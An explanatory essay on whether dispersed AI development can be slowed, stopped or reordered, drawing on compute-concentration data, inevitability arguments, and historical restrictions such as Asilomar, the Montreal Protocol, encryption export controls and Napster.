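# Whether Decentralised Markets and Networks Can Restrain or Accelerate Advanced AI

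## The question and the terms it needs

Many organisations build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and they answer to no common authority. The *frontier* is the most capable models at a given date and the few developers that make them. In late 2026 those developers are mainly the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek follow them. All of them depend on chip makers, on the cloud companies that rent out data centres, on investors and on customers, and governments tax, fund and regulate them. Researchers also publish ideas that anyone may use, and individuals download finished models and run them on their own machines.

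An activity is *decentralised* when many independent actors decide or run it and no single body can direct or stop them all. AI development fits that definition. Nobody is in a position to order Anthropic in San Francisco, Moonshot in Beijing and a hobbyist with a downloaded model to stop work on the same day. What this dispersal does to the pace of AI, and to anyone's power to change that pace, is a matter of dispute, and the dispute mixes up four claims:

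- Dispersed actors speed AI up. Rivals hurry to win customers, and many teams try many ideas at once.
- Dispersed actors slow AI down. Investors withhold money, courts make harm expensive, customers decline to buy, and rivals split scarce chips among themselves.
- Dispersal puts AI beyond anyone's control. When one actor stops, others carry on.
- Governments can still change the pace of AI, for example through export controls, subsidies or liability law.

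Dispersal can speed AI up and slow it down at the same time, and the overall pace depends on the balance between the two effects. Nobody can measure that balance directly, because that would require comparing our world with one in which a single body ran all AI research. The available evidence covers individual mechanisms, so estimating their combined effect takes judgement.

"Pace" is also ambiguous. It can mean how soon the frontier first reaches some capability, or how fast that capability then spreads from its first developer to others, which is called *diffusion*. Diffusion happens, for example, when a freely downloadable model matches what only a leading company's model could do a few months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates this lag at four months. A law that holds up new training runs may delay the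 frontier without slowing the diffusion of models that already exist.

Controlling AI development is different from changing its pace. A government that taxes fuel changes how much people drive without deciding where they go. It could likewise be true that no one can direct AI development and that governments can speed it up or slow it down. These claims contradict each other only if "control" means any influence at all, and few people who call AI uncontrollable need to defend a claim that strong.

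Two ideas from economics help explain why dispersed decisions might produce a pace of development that no participant would have chosen. An *externality* is a harm or benefit of an action to people other than the one who takes it. If criminals use a company's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears a loss that the company did not consider when it decided to release the model. By contrast, a laboratory that publishes a better training method helps rivals who paid nothing for it. Companies move faster than would be best for everyone when they ignore harms to others, and invest too little when they cannot charge for the benefits. A *collective action problem* arises when every member of a group would gain if they all did something, but each does better by leaving it to the others. For example, five developers might all prefer a slower race, but each might carry on for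 fear of losing customers to the other four.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how a computer turns an input into an output. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name data, algorithms and computing power as the three technical inputs to making a model. Skilled people have to bring the three together. The computing power used to train or run models is usually called *compute*. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 equalled about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

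A developer first buys or rents thousands of chips suited to the arithmetic of AI, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). It houses them in data centres and links them so closely that they work as one machine. During training, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token in a passage. The software compares the prediction with the real text, adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The developer then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers, and tests it. The finished model is a file, and the developer loads copies of it onto chips, where each copy answers requests. Engineers call this stage inference.

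Training compute is counted in *FLOP*, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a small model whose training took 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. The training used about 250,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 28 years on a single chip, and cost about €500,000. Frontier models take far more compute, which *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts at hundreds of thousands of GPUs running for several months.

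Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. The French company Mistral trained Large 4, a model with one trillion parameters, on 4,000 GPUs in roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). *Mistral Large 4* (Lautier) gives the number as 3,800 and reports that a compressed copy of about 610 gigabytes runs on four data-centre GPUs, about a thousandth of the number used for training. Those four GPUs don't have enough memory to repeat the training, and even if they did, it would take them over 160 years.

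Training takes far more compute than a single reply because it processes an enormous amount of text, while a reply involves only the tokens of one conversation. Training also updates the model's parameters throughout, which a reply does not. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a single inference takes roughly the square root of the training compute, though this varies considerably between models. By that rule, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would need about 10¹³ FLOP for one inference, ten trillion times less.

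Serving a model to the whole public takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI notes that all of a model's inferences over its lifetime often use much more compute in total than its training did, and OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and training and inference for about a billion users. The chips that trained a frontier model can also run a great many copies of it on the day it is ready. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate of "millions" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and points out that the number falls a hundredfold if each copy uses a hundred times more compute on its answers. So a person who obtains the weights of a strong model can use it, but cannot run as many copies as its developer can.

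A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. One example is Large 4, whose weights Mistral put on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The licence lets people use and modify the weights but requires anyone who resells access as a service to have an agreement with Mistral. Outsiders altered the file almost at once. Lautier mentions versions from a group called Unsloth that shrink it to as little as 233 gigabytes, with no public measurement of how much this reduces quality. Mistral cannot take those copies back. A company that keeps its weights closed has more control over its users, because their requests run on computers it owns or rents and it can refuse them.

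### Concentrated and dispersed stages

A small number of companies dominate the design and fabrication of advanced chips, as well as extreme ultraviolet lithography (the printing of very fine circuits with ultraviolet light), according to Sastry and colleagues. Ownership of the finished chips is somewhat broader, though it has narrowed. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, so a frontier developer may depend on a competitor for its compute.

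Training at the frontier is also concentrated. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 run from the equivalent of 615,000 H100 chips for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI. The ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, may have been ahead of OpenAI, with somewhere between 1.0 and 2.5 million. Yet the five American leaders together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest probably went to smaller developers of language models, people who run open-weight models, and other kinds of AI system, such as those that select what appears in social media feeds. A rule that applied only to the five leaders would leave out a great deal of hardware. That could change within a few years. In the essay's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a 20% share and grow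 a third faster than the world total. They would double their share in two and a half years and use about 80% of all AI compute within five.

The concentration is sharper by country. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in a database of notable models. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts the leading Chinese laboratories as globally competitive despite their smaller resources, which suggests that China's share of the frontier depends on skill as much as on hardware.

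The few companies at the frontier compete closely. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a survey by the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them in the final six weeks of that period. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the releases of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to between 9 and 17 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard.

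Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers from two models and vote, had a different leader that month. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon first in Arena's general ranking for mid-November, with 1,526 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, twentieth, with 1,487. The Elo formula converts a difference in points into an expected win rate, and this difference implies that users would prefer the leader in about 56% of direct comparisons. That margin is small, but votes measure what users like, and the two models may differ more on hard technical work.

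A stage can therefore be both concentrated and decentralised. A regulator could visit five rival companies in a week, but none of the five can direct the others. Similarly, two governments have jurisdiction over most of the world's frontier developers, but neither government can direct the other.

Research ideas, by contrast, are dispersed. Sastry and colleagues describe data, algorithms and trained models as easy to share and non-rivalrous, meaning that one party's use leaves no less for others. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and according to Sastry and colleagues they needed no unusual amount of data or compute to invent it. Downloaded models are also dispersed, among everyone who has kept a copy. Users are dispersed too, although the roughly one billion people who use OpenAI's products reach them through a single company.

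Much of the disagreement about control comes from people having different stages in mind. Inspectors could watch the handful of sites that make chips, but no authority could recall a model file once it is on thousands of private disks. What happens to AI as a whole depends on how far the dispersed stages can advance without fresh supplies from the concentrated ones. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best point for governments to act on, because it is physical and easy to count, and its owner can deny others its use. They accept that the argument weakens where small, specialised models can do serious harm, and as better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires.

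### Stopping, delaying and reordering

People who want to restrain a technology may want to prevent it entirely, delay it, or have something else arrive first. Preventing it entirely requires every capable actor in every country to hold back indefinitely, even as chips become cheaper and methods improve, because a single exception is enough to end the ban.

A delay requires less, because it has to bind only the actors who would otherwise succeed soon, and only for a time. One way to cause a delay is a *pause*, meaning a deliberate, temporary stop to training or releasing more capable models. Its effect depends on who takes part. If the leader stops alone, the next capability arrives when the second developer reaches it, so the delay cannot exceed the gap between the two. Three companies released flagship models within nine days in November 2026. A halt by any one of them would probably have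 held the frontier back very little, although release dates are only a rough guide to what each company had achieved in private. The value of a delay also depends on what people do with the time.

Reordering changes which uses of AI come first, usually by putting protective uses ahead of dangerous ones, and it can leave the overall pace unchanged. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI and advancing beneficial AI ahead of the rest as separate uses of compute policy. Companies already reorder on a small scale. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI gave only approved security customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model that found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before it published the weights of Large 4. Such head starts are short when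 a rival is close behind, and they help only if the people given early access fix the flaws they find.

Evidence about one of these aims is of little use in judging the others. A ban that smugglers defeat after ten years has failed to stop the technology, but it may have delayed it by a decade. The claim that nobody can control AI is strongest when applied to a permanent stop, because a single defector can undo it. The claim is weaker for a delay of a year or two, and weakest for an early start for defenders, which one company can arrange without anyone else's agreement.

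## The argument that dispersed development cannot be controlled

Writers were arguing that nobody could stop advanced AI long before most of the present companies existed. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that superhuman intelligence would appear between 2005 and 2030 and that events would then move too fast for people to control. He doubted that governments could prevent this even if all of them understood the danger and were terrified of it. Every advance in automation gives somebody an economic, military or artistic advantage, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought safety rules would fail for the same reason. Strict rules would make a machine less capable, and people competing with each other would choose the more capable one.

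The argument came up again in response to Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who called in Wired (2000) for "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared organisms and machines that could copy themselves and that nobody could recall. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that nanotechnology was not a single project that anyone could cancel, because many teams with different goals were all trying to make things smaller. He thought that giving up such work would be "economic suicide" for a company or a nation. He also expected a ban to drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise to themselves.

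In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this reasoning to present-day AI. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They think any nation that declines to adopt advanced AI will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world.

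These writers differ in detail, but their reasoning has a common core:

1. Each capable actor gains by advancing AI, whatever the others do.
2. There are many capable actors, so others can take the place of any that stops.
3. Nobody can enforce restraint on all of them.
4. Therefore, if advanced AI is possible at all, restraint by some actors changes who develops it and does not prevent it.

The conclusion follows if the premises stay true for long enough. But AI still arrives later if the actors who carry on have less money or skill than those who stop.

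### The gain from advancing

Commercial AI strongly supports the first premise. A developer earns money from each improved model, and can want the next step without wanting the final result. No single step is clearly the one to forbid, which may be part of why Vinge expected the work to continue even if governments were frightened.

Barnett and colleagues limit the premise to technologies that offer quick, overwhelming advantages and have no close substitute. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do nearly the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many states built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They treat human cloning as only an apparent exception, because it would take many decades to give anyone an advantage.

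Luke Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that no evidence could refute a claim of this kind, because whenever people give up a technology, someone can say afterwards that its advantage was too small or too slow. His objection is fair for past technologies but weaker for AI, because Barnett and colleagues say in advance that the advantage will be overwhelming, and events could prove them wrong. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which works on AI models that each serve one person, so both sides of this dispute have a business that fits their view.

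An actor can also lose by advancing a technology. Joy's main precedent for relinquishment is the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He says these weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the United States would have armed its enemies. AI has a similar asymmetry, since open-weight models match the leading ones within months. But unlike a biological weapon, a new AI model earns revenue during those months, so Joy's reasoning fits particular capabilities better than AI as a whole. A developer earns little from a model's ability to help design a pathogen, for example, and would suffer from a pandemic along with everyone else.

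The pressure to advance also changes over time. Most states use technology that others invented, and Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up its adoption, because they want to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. If they are right, the first premise is more secure when great powers are rivals than in calmer periods, and diplomacy could weaken the premise.

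A widespread belief that AI is unstoppable could also help to make it so, because a company that is certain its rivals will carry on sees little point in stopping. Dotson (2015) points to research on how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable. That belief may be correct about AI, but its popularity is poor evidence that it is.

### The number of capable actors

Independent inventions are the best historical evidence for the second premise. Barnett and colleagues mention Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, who independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. If Bell had given up, people would probably still have had telephones at about the same time.

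A gifted inventor with a workshop could not train a frontier model, though, because only a few companies have enough chips. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and they note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This is evidence that one company took its opportunity quickly, but it doesn't show how soon another would have done the same if OpenAI had never existed.

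Drago thinks that individual decisions made a large difference to AI in particular. Google published the design of the transformer when secrecy might have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return promised OpenAI a billion dollars when it was a non-profit. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which Drago says most people there did not expect to succeed, and the investment boom followed. He concludes that these choices brought general AI decades closer. That estimate is a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Google had kept the design secret. But the examples suggest that a few people can change the pace considerably. Drago adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, and cites Meta's billion-dollar offer to one of them.

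The more capable actors there are, the less likely it is that all of them hold back. Suppose each has a 95% chance of holding back in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that *n* actors all hold back for *t* years is then 0.95 raised to the power *n* × *t*.

| Capable actors | Chance that all hold back for one year | Chance that all hold back for ten years | Average time until the first defection |
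|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 36% | about 10 years |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% | about 2.5 years |

If ten actors each have a 95% chance of keeping to a ban in any given year, independently of one another, there is a better than even chance that all of them keep to it for a year, but they will almost certainly not all do so for a decade. The 95% figure is invented, and real actors are not independent. One defection would encourage others, which makes a long ban even harder to keep. But a single law or shared supplier can hold back several companies at once, and a defector still needs time to build the model.

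The second premise is therefore much stronger for diffusion than for the frontier. Thousands of people hold copies of open-weight models, but perhaps ten actors could train a model beyond the current best. Better algorithms could increase the number of actors who can do so, and the rising cost of each new model could reduce it.

### Enforcement, and what an authority needs to know

The third premise has a respectable precedent in economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how a society can make good use of its resources when nobody knows all the relevant facts. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. For example, a manager knows that a machine stands idle, and a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. Officials can't get this knowledge from statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences matter to the decision.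 Many of the facts would also be out of date by the time they reached the capital. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot must make most decisions.

They still need to know how their decisions fit with everyone else's, and Hayek argued that prices provide this information. If tin becomes scarce because somebody has found a new use for it or a mine has closed, its price rises, and users economise or switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy. This happens without anyone giving an order, and almost nobody needs to know why tin became scarce.

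The same process coordinates AI development. An engineer may know that a cluster of GPUs is free at night, and a start-up may know which law firms would pay for a contract checker. A ministry that tried to assign every chip and researcher would waste much of this knowledge, and AI would probably advance more slowly and less usefully.

Hayek's argument against central planning doesn't show that a prohibition must fail. By planning, he meant "direction of the whole economic system according to one unified plan", which requires much more knowledge than forbidding something. An authority that bans training runs above a certain size doesn't have to work out the best use of each chip. It has to detect such runs, and it may fail because developers hide them, rather than because the economy is too complex. Hayek also allowed that suitably chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific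 knowledge, which is a large part of an AI laboratory's knowledge.

His example of tin suggests a way to restrain even actors whom no government could identify. Users economise whatever the cause of the scarcity, so a government that taxed AI chips or reduced their supply would raise the price for every buyer, including those it had never heard of. But the higher price would also work against the government by rewarding anyone who knows of an unused stock or a gap in the rules, and officials will usually learn of these later than the people who exploit them.

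Joy argued that ideas are hard to control because, unlike uranium, they do not need mining or refining, and people can copy them freely. "Once they are out, they are out", he wrote. This description fits research and model weights, but not chips. Joy also thought that inspection becomes harder the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work. This is a serious problem for AI, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one. He considered the problem difficult but solvable, though a solution would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and report violations.

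Kurzweil's talk of economic suicide overstates his disagreement with this. He objected to giving up whole fields but accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a proposed guideline against building devices that can reproduce in the natural environment. Another was a design in which tiny machines could copy themselves only after fetching instructions from a secure central server. The server would be a single point of control over a widely dispersed technology, much as a company is for a model whose weights it keeps closed.

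His warning about underground work is persuasive for research that fits into a college laboratory, but less so for frontier AI. To train a frontier model in secret, a group would currently need a large fraction of the number of chips that a leading company uses, and a place to hide them. Smaller models need far fewer chips, and illicit developers could start from open weights. A ban might therefore leave terrorists with existing models or modest improvements on them, but it would be unlikely to leave them in the lead.

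The third premise correctly describes late 2026, but it is much less certain as a claim about what governments could do if they agreed. Vinge needs this stronger claim, as do Barnett and colleagues. Both support it mainly with the incentives described in the first premise and, in the case of Barnett and colleagues, with past bans that failed.

### What "eventually" leaves open

If the conclusion is true, someone will eventually build advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom carefully formulated this idea in *The Future of Humanity* as the *technological completion conjecture*. It holds that, unless research effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Even if nobody prioritises a capability, general knowledge and instruments keep improving until a tiny effort is enough to produce it.

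Bostrom wrote that the conjecture could be false if some physically possible capability is too difficult for any amount of research to achieve, or if people never develop the necessary technology even though they could. He set no date, so a capability that arrives after five hundred years satisfies the conjecture as well as one that arrives next year. He allowed that funding can make some capabilities arrive sooner, and that in a second run of history the Industrial Revolution might have come at a different time or not at all. He added that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies appear and on the laws and choices around them, and that people need not use a capability they have.

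Barnett and colleagues go further and expect "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever people choose now. They picture technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* traces this image to the 1980 board game *Civilization*. Barnett and colleagues argue that people discover the tree rather than design it, and that this is why separate societies arrived at many of the same inventions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for thousands of years, yet both had irrigation, currency, monumental stone buildings and professional armies.

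Technical dependencies partly determine the order in which technologies are developed, since nobody could have made a telescope before learning to grind lenses. But when several technologies are possible at the same time, people can choose which to develop. As Drago points out, software that defends computers can be developed before better software for attacking them. He also gives examples of societies that did without a useful invention. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, although the neighbouring Maya had built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Roman builders made a concrete whose recipe was then lost for nearly two thousand years.

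The two sets of examples are easier to reconcile if we separate long periods from short ones. Military–economic adaptationism, a position in the philosophy of technology, holds that technology shapes societies through competition. Societies that reject a powerful technology tend to lose wars or markets to those that adopt it, or eventually copy them. This leaves little room for refusal over centuries and across many societies, but a great deal within one industry over ten years. The Mexican societies that went without carts had no neighbours who used them, so going without was no disadvantage until the Spanish came. AI developers compete much more closely, which supports Barnett and colleagues on whether AI arrives, but less so on when it arrives and in what form.

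The form a technology takes can depend on who has influence at the time. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the electric motor in household refrigerators to the power that the electricity industry once had over consumers' choices, when gas refrigerators were a real alternative that would also have kept food cold. The equivalent dispute in AI is over whether systems will replace workers or assist them. Barnett and colleagues expect replacement to win in the long run, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no person present. Drago hopes that assisting systems can stay competitive if people invest in them early, just as subsidies and growing production made solar power cheap. Neither side has much evidence about AI as capable as the kind they describe.

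Proponents of inevitability concede most of this. Barnett and colleagues write that it may be possible to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use. Vinge said that nobody could prevent superhuman intelligence, but that people could still set the initial conditions and make some outcomes less harmful than others. Barnett and colleagues also argue against delay because full automation would bring cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, an argument they would not need if delay were impossible.

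Drago accuses them of inconsistency, since they recruit engineers to bring about something they call inevitable. The charge is only partly fair, because a person can believe an outcome is inevitable and still want it sooner. But anyone who believes a few more engineers would hasten AI must also accept that losing a few would slow it down.

When advanced AI arrives matters a great deal to people alive now. A decade's delay would give researchers time to make AI systems more reliable and governments time to prepare, but patients who needed cures from advanced AI would die in the meantime. Knowing that somebody will eventually build the technology does not help weigh those benefits against those deaths.

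### Dispersal as a safeguard

Some people welcome dispersal because they fear that a company or government with the only powerful AI could do as it liked. They want many parties to have the technology so that each can resist the others. Wanting dispersal is different from claiming that nobody can control AI, and supporters of dispersal often think it needs deliberate effort. Drago, for example, believes that the present course leads to a few companies owning the key computers and models. He proposes cheap models that people run on hardware they control, open-source AI, and training spread across many machines.

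His main reason is economic. In many oil-dependent countries, the state has little incentive to educate or protect its people because its revenue does not come from their work. A state or company that relied on AI labour could be in the same position. Citizens who owned useful AI systems would still produce something the powerful wanted, so they would keep some bargaining power.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a related approach called *defensive acceleration*. He wants inventors to concentrate on technologies that protect people, such as better defences against infection and hacking, and prefers those that do not give any central authority more power. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wants a decentralised network to develop general AI so that no company or state owns it.

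Bostrom's later work on the *vulnerable world hypothesis* raises the main objection. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that lets small groups destroy a civilisation. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. If a billion people could make one and only one in ten million wanted to use it, there would be a hundred attackers. Rivals who keep each other in check offer little protection, because the threat of retaliation won't deter an attacker who doesn't mind dying. Bostrom thinks that a society in this position would need far more intensive policing and stronger global government. Drago and Buterin fear such concentrated powers, and Bostrom recognises that people could abuse them.

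The seriousness of the objection depends largely on whether defence can keep up with attack. Joy thought it could not, because he expected self-copying technologies to be too powerful for any shield people could build in time. He also thought the shields might be as dangerous as the threats. Kurzweil took comfort from the record of computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He gave no calculation for this estimate, and computer viruses rarely kill anyone. The balance between attack and defence probably also varies by threat. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and some people will refuse it.

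A mixed policy could let general-purpose AI spread widely while restricting a few capabilities, such as the design of pathogens. This would partly address each fear, but somebody would have to enforce the restriction on everyone able to build a system with those capabilities, and according to the third premise, nobody can.

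## What happened when earlier technologies and networks were restricted

Governments and scientists have often tried to restrict technologies that many independent actors wanted. Seven of these attempts are especially useful for checking the claim that nobody can enforce such limits. Four took place in laboratories and factories, and three on computer networks.

### Laboratories and factories

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford University joined DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. The technique, recombinant DNA, would let biologists move genes between species, and nobody knew whether the altered organisms could spread disease. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that in 1974 Berg and other leading molecular biologists published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* agreeing to a voluntary moratorium on experiments until an international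 conference had considered the risks.

That conference met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. It adopted two principles, that researchers should plan for containment when they design an experiment and that they should match the containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible (*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*). In June the organisers published the conclusions in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned them into rules for the research it funded. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, credit the European Molecular Biology Organization with a key part in the guidelines of both the United States and Western Europe.

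No one is known to have broken the moratorium. The later rules were broken at least once, in 1977, when a team in San Francisco working on the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the Institutes had not yet certified. Some scientists had expected the precautions to be expensive. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier meeting that they would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer. The delay was short. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria, and the Institutes soon relaxed their rules.

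Biologists also had a selfish reason for restraint. *Trust in Science* cites Berg's later explanation that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". A brief voluntary pause would disrupt their research less than such restrictions.

Some of the same scientists tried again after 2012, when CRISPR–Cas9, a cheap method of cutting DNA, made it practical to edit human embryos. In 2015 they urged colleagues not to make changes that children would inherit. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, ignored them. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third such child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

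He showed that one determined person could break the ban. But for at least six years after his announcement, nobody else publicly reported such a birth, although many fertility clinics could have bought the tools. Demand was also weak, because the method could make unintended changes and most parents who fear passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead.

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised Asilomar, whereas states negotiated the Convention. The Convention prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspectors. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, the decision Joy later took as his model.

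The Soviet Union signed the Convention and secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives the Soviet programme in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

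The Convention therefore failed to restrain one of the two strongest military powers for well over a decade. It may have restrained weaker states more effectively, since most of them never built such weapons, but many had little use for weapons that are slow to act, unpredictable and dangerous to the attacker's own troops.

The Montreal Protocol was much more successful. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Protocol, which at first required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments banned CFCs, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in poorer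 ones, which received money to help them switch. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the UN estimates that they have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements.

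Some producers still broke the ban. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again within about two years. Scientists could discover the breach without inspecting factories because the gas was detectable thousands of kilometres away, whereas the Soviet laboratories left no such trace.

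### Computer networks

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Keys are strings of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. For most of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used spare time on about a hundred computers to find one such key in eight days. A 128-bit key, which American customers could use, would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as much work.

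Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon crossed the border over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries other than the United States. The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000.

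The controls made ordinary users less safe for most of a decade but barely hindered anyone who wanted strong encryption enough to look for it. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, and American companies such as Netscape shipped a weak version to foreign customers for years. As late as 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many web servers into using the old export-grade keys.

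Napster, which opened in June 1999, let people copy songs directly from one another's computers. Each user's program sent a list of songs to Napster's servers, which other users searched to find copies. Record companies sued in December 1999. Napster had about 26 million users in February 2001, but it had to close that July because nobody could search for songs without its servers.

Programmers then built networks without that weakness. In Gnutella, released in 2000, each computer passed a search on to its neighbours, so there was no central list to shut down. BitTorrent (2001) split a file into pieces and had every downloader pass pieces on to others. It originally needed a computer called a tracker to connect the participants, but from 2005 they could find each other without one. File sharing continued even though record companies sued more than 30,000 individual users over five years and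 the US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that companies which encouraged infringement were liable for it.

American revenue from recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2014, though economists dispute how much of the fall was due to file sharing. Revenue passed its 1999 level in 2021, before adjusting for inflation, and by then most of it came from streaming. Cheap, legal streaming that was easier to use than file sharing probably did more to reduce copying than the lawsuits did.

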